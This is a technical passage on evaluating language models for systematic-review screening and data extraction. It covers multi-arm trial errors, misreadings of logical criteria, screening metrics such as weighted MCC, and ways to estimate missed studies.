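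Offering an "unsure" option may not be enough on its own. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled* reports that Behrouzian and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did better when they excluded papers immediately than when they could label them as unsure. The contradiction rule is more specific because it defines the grounds for exclusion. *ReviewPilot* combines the option with the rule. Its prompt reserves "uncertain" for abstracts that leave the decision open, and allows exclusion only when the study's own work falls outside the review. It also tells the model to ignore topics that appear only as background, which should prevent some of the extra false positives.

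The nudge study did nearly the opposite. Under its checking prompt, the model must answer "No" if the text contradicts the claim or merely fails to support it. One criterion is that the intervention works through automatic, subconscious processes, which few authors other than behavioural scientists will mention. A plain report of a successful reminder letter could fail the check for that reason alone, even if it passed the keyword filter.

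Keeping unclear papers won't save every study with an unusual description. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) screened 1,131 records on what people communicate by where they look. Researchers in this field use different names for closely related things, and they may not describe a relevant study as being about the meaning of gaze. Records marked "unclear" stayed in, but two runs of GPT-5.4 still missed about 55 of the 316 studies found to be eligible (17%), and the human screeners missed about as many. The real losses may be larger, because nobody checked the full texts of papers dropped earlier. Figalová and colleagues judged eligibility from the full texts, so some of the missed abstracts may not have contained enough information for anyone to recognise the study.

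## Errors with multi-arm studies and multi-part criteria

A model can recognise every term in a paper and still connect them wrongly. If a study has several arms, the model has to match each treatment, number and result to the right group. If the criteria have several parts, it has to find the right passage for each part and then combine its answers as the reviewers intended.

Suppose the invented flu trial had split its 1,840 patients into four arms of 460 instead of two.

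| Arm | Vaccinated by 31 December |
|---|---|
| Usual care | 248 (54%) |
| Text message | 281 (61%) |
| Phone call | 271 (59%) |
| Text message and phone call | 294 (64%) |

Four arms allow six comparisons, two of which isolate the effect of the text message: the message versus usual care, and the message plus a call versus the call alone. A model that swapped the results for usual care and the text message would report a loss of seven percentage points instead of a gain, even though every number in its table would still appear in the paper.

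### Flat lists and hidden comparators

Chauhan and colleagues saw less consistency in studies with several nudges or arms. They give no figures or examples, but their output format probably contributed. It has one list for nudge types, one for biases, and one text field each for the problem behaviour and the target behaviour, but no field for the arm. Suppose one arm of a trial receives a letter about how many neighbours have been vaccinated, and another receives a pre-booked appointment. Even a model that read the paper perfectly could only return "norms" and "default", without showing which arm had which nudge. In a published output for a trial with young people living with HIV, the model listed two nudge types, one bias and three risky behaviours, so a reader can't tell which nudge was meant to change which behaviour. A separate record for each arm would fix the format, but the model would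 still have to fill it in correctly.

In the medical reviews, Looareesuwan and colleagues traced Llama 3.1's trouble with comparators to papers that described them only indirectly, placed them within a multi-arm design, or called them "standard care". "Standard care" doesn't name a treatment, so a reader has to know what patients would normally have received. In heart failure, it may mean a specific combination of recommended drugs. Four of Llama's seven misses at full text came from the review of heart failure treatments, which fits this explanation, but the main article doesn't link individual misses to causes.

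The prompt also combined intervention and comparator into one question, because the two were hard to separate in some of the reviews. A "False" therefore doesn't show whether the model misjudged the treatment, the comparator or the connection between them.

### Right numbers in the wrong rows

*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of results attached to the wrong group. The researchers prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro once to make a table of results from the main report of IPSOS, a lung cancer trial that compared the drug atezolizumab with chemotherapy. IPSOS has only two arms, but the table needed 12 rows because each arm had one row for all patients and five for groups defined by how many tumour cells carried a protein called PD-L1.

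Ren and colleagues report that 8 of the 12 rows contained errors and 2 rows were left out. The corrections in their table fall in only seven rows, so the eight may be a miscount. The two rows for all patients were correct. For overall survival, they report that 55.6% of cells were correct, which is consistent with 20 of 36. In 12 of those 20, the correct entry was "not reported".

In two of the PD-L1 groups, Gemini swapped the median survival times of the two arms. Among patients with PD-L1 on 1 to 49% of their tumour cells, for example, it assigned 8.4 months and 10.2 months to the wrong treatments, which reverses the apparent benefit. A program that only searched the article for each number would miss the error, because both numbers appear there.

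One run on one trial can't provide an error rate, especially since Ren and colleagues chose the trial to illustrate the problem and deliberately left the prompt unrefined. They report that stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.8 make fewer of these errors, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro itself filled in the whole table correctly when it worked in stages within their extraction system.

In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) scored arm descriptions separately from other kinds of data. They trained LEADS, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 634,000 examples drawn from published reviews, articles and trial registries, and compared it with general models such as GPT-4o.

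| Data extracted | LEADS accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Study characteristics | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Arm design | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Participant statistics | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Trial results | 0.78 | 0.45 |

Arm design was the weakest of the four for LEADS and tied for weakest for GPT-4o. But a program scored the text by its similarity to a reference answer, so a correct description in different words could count as wrong. The scores also don't distinguish a badly worded arm from a swapped one. When two annotators checked a subset by hand, LEADS scored 56.7% on trial results and GPT-4o scored 55.7%. LEADS's advantage in the table may therefore come partly from the automatic scoring.

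A second reading by a model may not catch a swap. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues planted errors in a table of data from ten documents and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the table with the documents (*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, 2025). They changed dates and policy objectives, inserted random sentences, and swapped the contents of some columns and some rows. Claude found 2 of the 39 errors, one wrong date and one random sentence. It missed the column and row swaps, which affected 40 cells, and cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries.

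This test is only indirect evidence about trial arms. It used a 2024 Claude model, which had to check five documents on health and planning policy at once, and each row was a different document. A simple text search could have caught the swapped rows, because the sentences came from a different document. But it would have missed the swapped columns, and it would also miss two arms swapped within one article.

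### How small errors accumulate

If each cell in a table is correct with probability p and errors are independent, all n cells are correct with probability pⁿ. Recording five fields for each of four study arms takes 20 cells. At 95% accuracy per cell, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Accuracy per cell | Two arms, 10 cells | Four arms, 20 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
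| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

To get 95% of four-arm tables wholly right, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.7% per cell.

Real errors often come in groups, which affects how many tables are fully correct. Suppose a model's only mistake is to swap all the data of two arms in one table out of ten, and those arms hold half the table's cells. The average accuracy per cell is still 95%, but 90% of the tables are perfect. The other 10% are more dangerous than tables with one wrong digit because swapped arms can reverse a study's conclusion. Average accuracy per cell would be the same if the same number of errors were scattered across all the tables.

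Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested how well two language models extract details from studies when more of those details have to be matched with each other. The simplest queries required one detail, such as the country or the sample size. Harder ones required a population matched with its sample size, and then the country as well. The hardest required a complete statistical result, including the variables, their roles, the method and the effect size. Across studies from five disciplines, the models did moderately well on single details, but their reliability on complete results was close to zero. Performance was worse when a prompt contained several papers.

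Tan and D'Souza attribute the decline to models connecting items wrongly, not failing to recognise them. The models reversed cause and outcome variables, mixed details from different analyses, merged several results into one, and attached numbers to the wrong variables. These specific errors are better evidence than the near-zero score, which alone doesn't prove the explanation because mistakes in individual fields would compound to produce much the same decline. A model that got each of six fields right 60% of the time would get all six right only about 5% of the time, even if it never confused one analysis with another. The models made these errors on studies of statistical associations, but swapping two variables is much like swapping two study arms.

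Newer systems do much better. Ren and colleagues' system uses Gemini 3 Flash, a DeepSeek reasoning model and a customised Gemma 4 together. They tested it on 30 randomly chosen cancer trials and counted an entry as correct only if the estimate and both ends of its confidence interval exactly matched the article.

| Patients | Correct entries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trial population | 149 of 174 | 86% |
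| PD-L1 subgroups | 541 of 630 | 86% |
| All entries | 690 of 804 | 86% |

The subgroups were no harder than the whole population, which suggests that the system mostly avoided the mistakes in the IPSOS table. Of the 71 wrong entries that the system had marked as high confidence, Ren and colleagues attribute 50 to problems in the sources, such as blurred figures or conflicting versions of a trial's results, and 21 to the models.

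But each trial had about 27 entries on average. At 86% accuracy per entry, fewer than 2% of trials would have a fully correct table if errors were independent. The real share is probably higher because errors can cluster in one trial, for example when a blurred figure spoils many entries, but Ren and colleagues don't report it. They also didn't run a single model on the same 30 trials, so the gain from using several models is unknown.

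### Deciding which result to look for

Even when a model picks the right arm, there may be several correct numbers for the same outcome. The documentation for an automated review system, *meta-pipe* (2026), lists two errors of this kind, extracting data from the wrong table and confusing two ways of counting patients. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all patients in the group they were assigned to, while a per-protocol analysis covers only those who followed the planned treatment. In the invented trial, the text-message arm has 460 patients by the first count but might have 430 by the second if 30 never received the message.

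*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses these errors by specifying the result before looking for the number. The system defines each target by its comparison, population, outcome, time point and analysis conditions. A target might be "text message against usual care, all assigned patients, vaccinated, by 31 December, unadjusted". The model first records the results a paper reports, along with these features, and then judges which result fits the target. Ordinary code does the arithmetic and checks that each source reference leads to a real passage. If no single result fits, the system leaves the question open instead of combining numbers from different time points or populations.

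MetaRigor reached an F1 of 86% for delivering complete results when Xie and colleagues gave it correct material from the earlier steps. For a yes-or-no outcome such as vaccination, a complete result means the number of events and the number of patients in both groups. When the steps ran in sequence, so that errors could carry over from one to the next, F1 fell to 77%, still almost ten points higher than the strongest competing system. The sequential test covered only seven cases, so the difference between the two scores gives a rough idea of how errors accumulate.

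Ren and colleagues' system also sets the table's structure before filling it in. Models list the treatments, subgroups and outcomes in the article, using a separate prompt for each, and then merge different names for the same thing. They then fill in a table with columns for the arm, population and subgroup, and for each cell the software retrieves only the passages that match those labels. Either approach would suit the nudge database, where each row could hold one nudge, the arm that received it and the arm it was compared with.

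### "Or", "not" and "at least half"

Eligibility criteria have a structure too, because reviewers write alternatives, exceptions and thresholds as well as simple requirements. Models have misread each of these.

| What the reviewers meant | How the model went wrong | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one item on a list is enough | Required every item | Qwen 2.5 |
| Exclude tasks that are not software development | Gave the right reason but the wrong verdict | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
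| At least half the patients must qualify | Rejected groups in which most patients qualified | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Adults aged 18 or older | Rejected studies of people over 40 or over 70 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In the review of time pressure, a paper had to meet only one of two inclusion criteria, but the prompt omitted this and the models sometimes required both. Mäntylä and colleagues found the four papers wrongly excluded this way by rerunning the screening with a separate judgement on each criterion and a program to combine the answers.

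The models usually required a paper to meet all the separate criteria, but they sometimes accepted a paper that met only one. Some overall verdicts also contradicted the model's own answers on the individual criteria. Stating in the prompt that either criterion is enough would therefore help only if the model applied that rule.

The error with "not" came from an exclusion criterion worded "The task studied is not a software development task." For a paper about programming, the model must judge this statement false and then recognize that a false exclusion criterion keeps the paper in. Gemini 2.5 Flash got most such cases right, and GPT-4.1 mini didn't make the mistake at all. Rewriting the rule as an inclusion criterion, "The task studied is a software development task", keeps the meaning and removes the double negative.

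Qwen's misreading of lists could do more damage at the full-text stage, where missing information was a reason to exclude a paper. If a review accepts any of three outcomes, such as heart attack, stroke or death, and a study reports only strokes, a model that requires all three would reject the study because two are missing.

The age and majority rules concern how the study's patients overlap with the review's target population. If all of them qualify, as people over 70 do in a review of adults, the study passes. If only some qualify, the model has to find their share, which the abstract may not report, and then determine whether it is large enough. When the paper does report the numbers, the model could extract the youngest age or the share of qualifying patients and leave the comparison to a program, to avoid errors such as treating 70 as less than 18.

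More recent models still miss studies when the criteria are complicated. Ren and colleagues wrote five conditions for a review of colorectal cancer trials. One allowed earlier chemotherapy only if it had ended more than six months before the patient joined the trial or relapsed. Another allowed patients whose cancer had spread to the brain, but only if it was treated and stable. Of 98 trials, 25 were eligible. Average recall over 30 runs was 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92% for ChatGPT 5.1 and 83% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, with people deciding the cases a model left open. Human screening had a recall of 85%. The results don't show which condition caused each miss, so some errors may be unrelated to the logic of the criteria.

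### One question per criterion

Mäntylä and colleagues recommend asking about each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary code. A review with two alternative inclusion criteria, A and B, and one exclusion criterion, C, would use this rule:

include = (A or B) and not C

Each prompt contains one criterion and the paper's title and abstract, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "unclear". For a lenient first screen, the code can exclude a paper only if the answers to A and B are both a clear "no", or the answer to C is a clear "yes". The code applies the rule the same way to every paper, and the team can test it on a few made-up answers before screening begins. The separate answers also show which criteria excluded a paper.

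Mäntylä and colleagues don't report whether overall accuracy improved when they screened the time-pressure papers this way. The method also uses more tokens, because it repeats the abstract in a separate call for each criterion.

With the prompt that Looareesuwan and colleagues used, the model judges the PICOS parts one after another. But it does so in a single reply and applies the final rule itself, so it can still contradict its own answers.

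Separate questions carry their own risk. Suppose the model correctly passes 97% of eligible papers on each of five criteria. A paper has to pass all five, so if the errors are independent, overall recall is 0.97⁵, or 86%. Recall could be as high as 97% if the same difficult papers failed every criterion, or as low as 85% if no paper failed more than one. To reach 95% with independent errors, the model would need about 99% on each criterion. (Alternatives have the opposite effect. A paper that meets both A and B is lost only if the model gets both wrong, which at 97% each would happen to about one paper in 1,100.)

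A single prompt for the whole decision doesn't avoid this problem, since the model still has to judge all five criteria. None of these studies compared the two approaches on the same papers with the same model, so it is unclear which loses more eligible papers.

Ranking papers instead of excluding them after one "no" can limit the damage, because a wrong answer lowers a paper's position but doesn't necessarily remove it. Wang and colleagues had LEADS answer "yes", "partially yes", "no" or "uncertain" for each criterion, and combined the answers into a score. In a test on 200 reviews, each with 2,000 candidate papers, the top 50 generally contained more than 80% of the eligible papers. Someone still has to decide how far down the list to read. The test compared models but didn't measure how much asking about each criterion separately helped.

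Splitting up the criteria can also hide whether a multi-arm study makes the comparison a review needs. For example, a trial might give one group a text message and a home visit, another group a phone call, and a third group usual care. A model that checks separately for a text message and for usual care would be right to find both, but no comparison isolates the text message, because the home visit could explain any difference.

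The questions about intervention and comparator therefore have to refer to the same pair of arms. Looareesuwan and colleagues' combined question allows this but doesn't require the model to name the pair. A stricter method would be to have the model list the arms, generate every pair with code, and then ask the model whether each pair fits the review. With four arms, this takes up to six questions instead of one. A team could leave this step until full-text screening, since an abstract may not describe every arm.

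## Measuring screening errors

The choice of score can affect whether asking one question per criterion looks better than using a single prompt. The most familiar score is accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. It is a poor measure when few papers are eligible, as in Looareesuwan and colleagues' review of antiviral drugs after kidney transplants, where only 21 of 3,055 records were eligible.

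| Method | Eligible papers found, of 21 | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 20 | 325 | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 295 | 90.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17 | 39 | 98.6% |
| Rejecting every record | 0 | 0 | 99.3% |

The review has 144 ineligible records for each eligible one, so accuracy mostly depends on how many records a model rejects. It ranks the three models in the reverse order of how well they find eligible studies, and it ranks a program that rejects every record above all three.

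Lost evidence measures the more serious error directly:

lost evidence = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

The share of relevant records wrongly rejected is 5% for Llama, 10% for Gemini and 19% for Qwen, and it would be 100% for a model that rejected everything. This share can't be the only score, because a model that accepted every record would wrongly reject none but save no screening work.

Li and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of ineligible papers that the model excludes. A model that rejects every paper scores only 50% on this measure. Llama comes first with 92%, ahead of Gemini and Qwen with 90% each. The drawback is that the proportion of eligible papers in a review, rather than a deliberate choice, determines how much a missed study counts relative to a false positive. In the kidney review, one missed study lowers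 balanced accuracy as much as 144 false positives do. In a review with equal numbers of eligible and ineligible papers, a missed study and a false positive lower it equally.

### Two correlation coefficients

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect decisions, about 0 for chance and negative for decisions worse than chance. It is undefined for a model that gives every paper the same answer, because one of the sums under the square root in its denominator is then zero.

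The ordinary coefficient treats a missed study and an unnecessary reading alike. Madeyski and colleagues therefore propose a weighted version, in which each eligible paper counts w times:

weighted MCC = w(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(wTP + FP)(wTP + wFN)(TN + FP)(TN + wFN)]

They illustrate it with the two Llama models from the biomedical review with 172 eligible papers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama3-Athene 70B |
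|---|---|---|
| True positives | 82 | 47 |
| False negatives | 90 | 125 |
| False positives | 281 | 82 |
| True negatives | 4,048 | 4,242 |
| Lost evidence | 52% | 73% |
| MCC | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Weighted MCC, w = 10 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the top of the ordinary formula is 82 × 4,048 − 281 × 90, or 306,646, and the bottom is about 1,057,600, for a score of 0.29. With a weight of ten, the top becomes 3,066,460 and the bottom about 6,368,900, for a score of 0.48. Llama 3.1 8B's score rises more than Athene's because most of the papers it accepted were false positives, and the weighting reduces their effect.

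Weighting has the same effect as copying every eligible paper ten times and calculating the ordinary coefficient on the larger set. The result therefore depends heavily on how many papers were eligible to begin with. Madeyski and colleagues advise journal reviewers to expect a weighted value below the ordinary one, and to take a higher value as a sign of unusually high recall. But in their own example, the weighted value is also higher for Athene, which found only 27% of the eligible papers. When eligible papers are rare, weighting usually raises the coefficient.

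The weighted coefficient can also give a different result from the simpler weighted error (false positives plus ten times the missed studies). In a software engineering review of 134 papers, GPT-4 had nearly the same weighted error at a strict threshold (177) as at a looser one (175), but its weighted coefficient was 0.33 at the strict threshold and 0.20 at the looser one. Madeyski and colleagues explain that the coefficient also counts the strict threshold's 18 additional correct exclusions. But those 18 papers were false positives at the looser threshold, so the weighted error already reflects the change. The weighted error is the better measure for a team that considers one missed study as bad as ten false positives.

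Still, either weighted score is far better than accuracy. Madeyski and colleagues recalculated the results of an earlier software engineering benchmark. In one review of 9,695 papers, a different model scored best on each of the three measures, accuracy and the two coefficients.

| Model | Eligible papers found, of 515 | False positives | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 213 | **94.4%** | 0.39 | 0.47 |
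| GPT-4.1 mini | 289 | 331 | 94.3% | **0.48** | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 485 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 0.40 | **0.72** |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 505 | 7,598 | 21.5% | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The most accurate model lost 63% of the eligible papers, and rejecting everything would have been slightly more accurate still, at 94.7%.

### How much a missed study should count

Few researchers report enough to make such comparisons. Madeyski and colleagues looked at 29 evaluations of language models for screening, taken from two earlier reviews and their own informal searches. Seventeen reported accuracy, and only three reported the Matthews coefficient. Seven gave all four counts for each model. Five claimed to measure saved work, but none subtracted anything for missed studies. The 29 papers are a convenience sample, and one researcher extracted the data, but most of these facts are easy to check.

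Ten of the 29 did consider that the two errors have different costs, though they handled it in different ways. One counted a missed study as 30 false positives and another required a recall of at least 95%. A third used F2, a relative of F1 that favours recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Madeyski and colleagues suggest a weight of ten where there is no better information, but admit they have no independent reason for that number. As indirect support, they report that using the weighted coefficient instead of the ordinary one changed which model was chosen in 12 of 22 software engineering reviews. The choice changed at a weight of 6.4 or less in every case, with a median of about 2.7, so they conclude that ten is a cautious default.

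That argument is circular. They compared the best model at a weight of one with the best model at a weight of ten, so the switch from one model to the other had to fall between those weights. The comparison can't show whether a third model would be best at a weight of 30. In the kidney review, Qwen has the lowest weighted error until a missed study counts as much as about 95 false positives. A weight of ten would therefore select Qwen, even though it lost 19% of the evidence.

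It may be easier to ask reviewers how many extra papers they would read to find one more study. In the review of 9,695 papers, GPT-4o found 196 more eligible papers than GPT-4.1 mini but added 1,412 false positives, or about 7 for each extra study. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 nano would find another 20 studies, but reviewers would have to read 293 extra papers for each one. Most teams would probably read 7 extra papers to find a study, but not 293. But setting one limit for all studies assumes they are equally valuable, and as Madeyski and colleagues point out, missing a badly flawed study matters less than missing a rigorous one.

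### Precision falls as eligible papers become rarer

Precision depends on the search as well as the model. If p is the share of records that are eligible, then

precision = recall × p / [recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

As the share of eligible records falls, false positives make up more of the records a model includes, so its precision falls. A model with a recall of 95% and a specificity of 98% has a precision of 98% when half the records are eligible, 32% when 1% are, and 9% when 0.2% are.

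*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* found the same pattern in 23 Cochrane reviews, using models from 2024. The researchers first tested the models on 800 records, 271 (34%) of which were eligible. They then ran five models on 119,695 records from repeated searches. These included the same 271 eligible papers, or about one in 440 records.

| Model | Recall, 800 records | Precision, 800 records | Recall, full search | Precision, full search |
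|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.93 | 82% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 0.87 | 76% | 0.068 |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 0.82 | 90% | 0.038 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 0.58 | 84% | 0.008 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 0.46 | 100% | 0.004 |

In the full search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall stayed the same and its specificity rose from 97% to 98%, but it had to judge about 119,000 ineligible records instead of 529. It accepted about 2,100 of them, along with 223 eligible papers.

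The opposite can happen in a small, well-targeted search. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, a platform built on GPT-4 Turbo reached a precision of 86% on abstracts about the cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal vaccines. But people had judged 119 of the 160 abstracts eligible, so accepting all of them would have given a precision of 74%. The platform wrongly accepted 17 of the 41 ineligible abstracts. If only 1% of records were eligible and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 2%.

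### Estimating what the model threw away

In a live review, recall depends on papers that nobody has read. The usual remedy, missing from the nudge study, is to draw a random sample from the excluded records, have people read it, and scale up the number of misses:

estimated missed papers = excluded records × misses in sample / sample size

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, did this for a real review on automating literature reviews. Their benchmark follows 42,981 records through title and abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. They labelled 2,000 records by hand and used most of them to test 22 models whose weights anyone can download. They chose the model combination with the highest precision among those that found every eligible paper in the test set, and ran it on the remaining 40,981 records.

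The models accepted 4,165 of those records. People checked all of them and kept 1,767, which brought the total to 1,819 eligible papers, including 52 from the first set. Nobody had read the 36,816 records the models rejected. Zabaleta and Lin checked a random sample of 500 of these and found 2 eligible papers.

Two misses in 500 rejected records is a rate of 0.4%, which they describe as low. But there are so many rejected records that this rate implies about 147 lost papers beside the 1,819 found, or 7.5% of the evidence. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two misses. The 95% interval runs from about 18 to 529 lost papers, or 1% to 23% of the evidence.

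A larger sample would narrow the range. If the rate stayed at 0.4%, the intervals would be roughly these:

| Rejected records checked | Misses found | Estimated lost papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 147 | 18–529 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 147 | 64–290 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 147 | 90–227 |

Even if a sample of n records contains no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For a sample of 500 records, that is 0.6%, or about 220 papers lost from the full set.

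(Madeyski and colleagues advise against binomial intervals like these because abstracts in a review aren't independent of one another. For a simple random sample from a fixed pile, though, the random draw is enough to justify the calculation.)

The "perfect recall" that Zabaleta and Lin used to choose their models is weaker evidence than it sounds because the test set contained so few eligible papers. The 2,000 labelled records included only 52, so the 1,800 in the test set included at most 52. Even finding 52 out of 52 would be compatible with a true recall of 93%. The measured recall is also likely to be too high because the researchers chose the combination for missing none in that same test set. They report that accepting a recall of 98% would raise precision from 0.28 to 0.41, and accepting 95% would raise it to 0.45, but the difference between 100% and 98% is about one paper.

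The first set also had a smaller share of eligible records than the rest, 2.6% compared with at least 4.3%, and chance can't easily explain the difference. The 2,000 records may not have been a random sample, in which case the recall measured on them may not apply to the rest. Or the annotators may have been more generous with papers that the models had already accepted, in which case some of the 1,819 papers shouldn't have been included.

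Alternatively, a team can label a random sample of all the records before screening starts and measure recall on that. This works badly when eligible papers are rare. In the Cochrane searches, a sample of 500 would contain about one. Sampling the exclusions has a related problem, since most of the records the team reads are obviously irrelevant. A team that runs several models could sample more heavily from excluded records that one or two of the models accepted, where misses are probably more common, and correct for this when estimating the total number of misses.

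### When the reference label is wrong

All of these scores treat the human label as correct. *Updated Approach to Error Rates in Systematic Review Screening* cites a 2020 estimate that people misjudge about 10.8% of records when screening abstracts. Its own analysis combined data from several screening projects and found an overall error rate of 3.5%, with a wide interval of 0.4% to 6.6%. That figure also covers full-text screening and screening with AI, so it doesn't show that people have improved. The rate for wrongful exclusions alone was 10.9%.

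The 2020 estimate counts some sensible decisions as errors. It compares each abstract decision with the later decision on the full text, so a reviewer who rightly kept an unclear abstract is marked wrong if the paper turned out to be ineligible. This was common among the Cochrane reviewers, whose abstract screening had a precision of only 0.235 when judged against the studies they finally included. They kept more than four abstracts for each study in the review.

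Wrongful exclusions are harder to excuse. When three researchers screened the balanced Cochrane set, their recall was between 72% and 78%, lower than that of several models. These figures probably understate what a review team can do, because the original review teams knew their subjects and what they were looking for. The same article cites earlier work in which trained screeners had a recall of 87% alone and 97% in pairs. A model with a recall of 90% may therefore miss more relevant studies than two careful people working together, but fewer than one working alone.

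Even rare human labelling errors can distort a model's scores when few papers are eligible. Suppose a search finds 1,000 records, 20 of them eligible. Reviewers correctly label all 20 but also label 1% of the others as eligible, which adds about 10 false labels. A model that made no mistakes would find only 20 of the about 30 papers labelled eligible, so it would appear to miss a third of them.

Measured errors also depend on the stage at which people made the labels. In the vaccine review, the reviewers excluded a study at the abstract stage only if all its participants were under 18, but at full text they excluded any study with participants under 18. A study of adults and teenagers should therefore pass the first stage and fail the second. A model that correctly passed this study at the abstract stage would get a false positive if it were scored against the full-text labels.

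The number of relevant papers a model is found to miss can depend heavily on whether it is judged by human decisions on abstracts or on full texts. Madeyski and colleagues describe a test by Felizardo and others in which GPT-4, judged by the decisions on abstracts, missed 16 papers in one software engineering review and 35 in another, about a quarter of the relevant papers in each. Only 2 of the 16 and 4 of the 35 still counted as lost evidence after full-text screening, presumably because people rejected the rest once they had read them.

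Rechecking disagreements between the model and human screeners can correct many labels. Tran and colleagues found 97 records this way that people had wrongly excluded and GPT-3.5 Turbo had kept. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, ran GPT-5 on the same full texts as two human screeners in three orthopaedic reviews, which can also reveal studies that both people missed. Ideally, the person who settles a disagreement should not know which decision came from the model. Rechecking disagreements can't find papers that the model and the people both got wrong.

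An annotator who labels the same record the same way twice may still be wrong both times. Zabaleta and Lin relabelled 250 of their records after 8 to 12 weeks and reached the same decision on 99.6% of them, but an annotator who misunderstood a criterion the first time could easily misunderstand it the same way again.

### Contamination and unreadable answers

Many tests use reviews that were already public when the model was trained, so the training data may have included the review and its list of included studies. A model that has memorized the list could score well without applying the criteria, and would do worse on a new review. Researchers call this data contamination. It is less of a concern if the training data included the individual studies, because many of the papers in a new review will also have been in the training data.

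The safest test uses an unpublished review, and the next best uses one published after the model's training data ended. Of the 29 evaluations that Madeyski and colleagues examined, nine were prospective. Only one of the retrospective studies reported using reviews published after the model's release. Adam and colleagues (2026) have since tested 515 prompts with Llama and Mistral models on four medical reviews published after the models' training cut-offs. Recall averaged 84% and precision 19%. They didn't compare these results with results on older reviews, so the study doesn't show how much contamination inflates scores elsewhere.

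Madeyski and colleagues checked whether contamination could explain why their two coefficients often selected different models. They reasoned that the coefficients should disagree less if the models remembered the answers, yet disagreements were most common in the review the models were most likely to have seen. This supports their point about the coefficients, but it doesn't show whether contamination inflated the models' recall in that review.

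Once a benchmark is published, later models may train on its labels. *SciLitBench*'s labels were new when Zabaleta and Lin tested their models in 2026, but the labels are now public.

Unusable answers can also distort scores. A model may return an error, refuse to answer, or write a paragraph without a verdict. Suppose there are 20 eligible papers, and a model includes 15, excludes 2 and gives no usable answer for 3.

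| Treatment of the 3 unreadable answers | Recall |
|---|---|
| Leave the papers out of the score | 15 of 17, or 88% |
| Count them as excluded | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Count them as included | 18 of 20, or 90% |

Madeyski and colleagues recommend the last option, because in a real review these papers should go to a person. The study of 23 Cochrane reviews used the same rule. The rule has to apply to ineligible papers too. Otherwise, failing to answer could raise a model's recall without adding to the number of papers people have to read.

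Models usually return a usable answer when screening abstracts. ChatGPT at first returned errors for about 2% of papers in three software engineering reviews, and a retry resolved all of them. Models have more trouble with full texts. Zabaleta and Lin found that some smaller models, or models that could take in less text at once, followed the instruction to answer "yes" or "no" only about 40% of the time. They used a second model to turn the longer replies into verdicts so that they could score the decision separately from its format.

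### Recall and precision in 2026

Models released in 2026 can screen very well, but the same model's recall can be twice as high in one test as in another. Li and colleagues report F1 and F2 scores between 0.88 and 0.98 for the five proprietary models in their materials science tests. Scores that high require recall of at least about 85% and precision of at least about 79%. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* found much lower recall.

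| Test | Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science, three topics | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, Qwen3.7-Max | At least 85% | At least 79% |
| Software engineering benchmark | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 79% |
| Software engineering benchmark | GPT-5.5 | 47% | 65% |
| Software engineering benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 65% |
| Software engineering benchmark | GPT-4.1 (2025) | 69% | 58% |

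Both tests included Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the age of the models can't explain the gap. The same model also found 91% of the eligible trials in Ren and colleagues' colorectal cancer review, although people judged the cases it left undecided.

The labels probably explain much of the difference. In materials science, experts labelled the papers using the same written criteria that the models received. The software engineering labels come from published reviews, where screeners may have applied unwritten rules. A second human screening of the same records would show how much of the 53% that Claude Opus 4.7 lost was avoidable.

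The newer models in the software engineering test were also stricter. For every 100 eligible papers, Claude Opus 4.7 would find 47 and wrongly include about 12 others, while GPT-4.1 would find 69 and wrongly include about 50. Most review teams should prefer GPT-4.1, the older model, because it would find 22 more eligible papers, with fewer than two more unnecessary readings for each.

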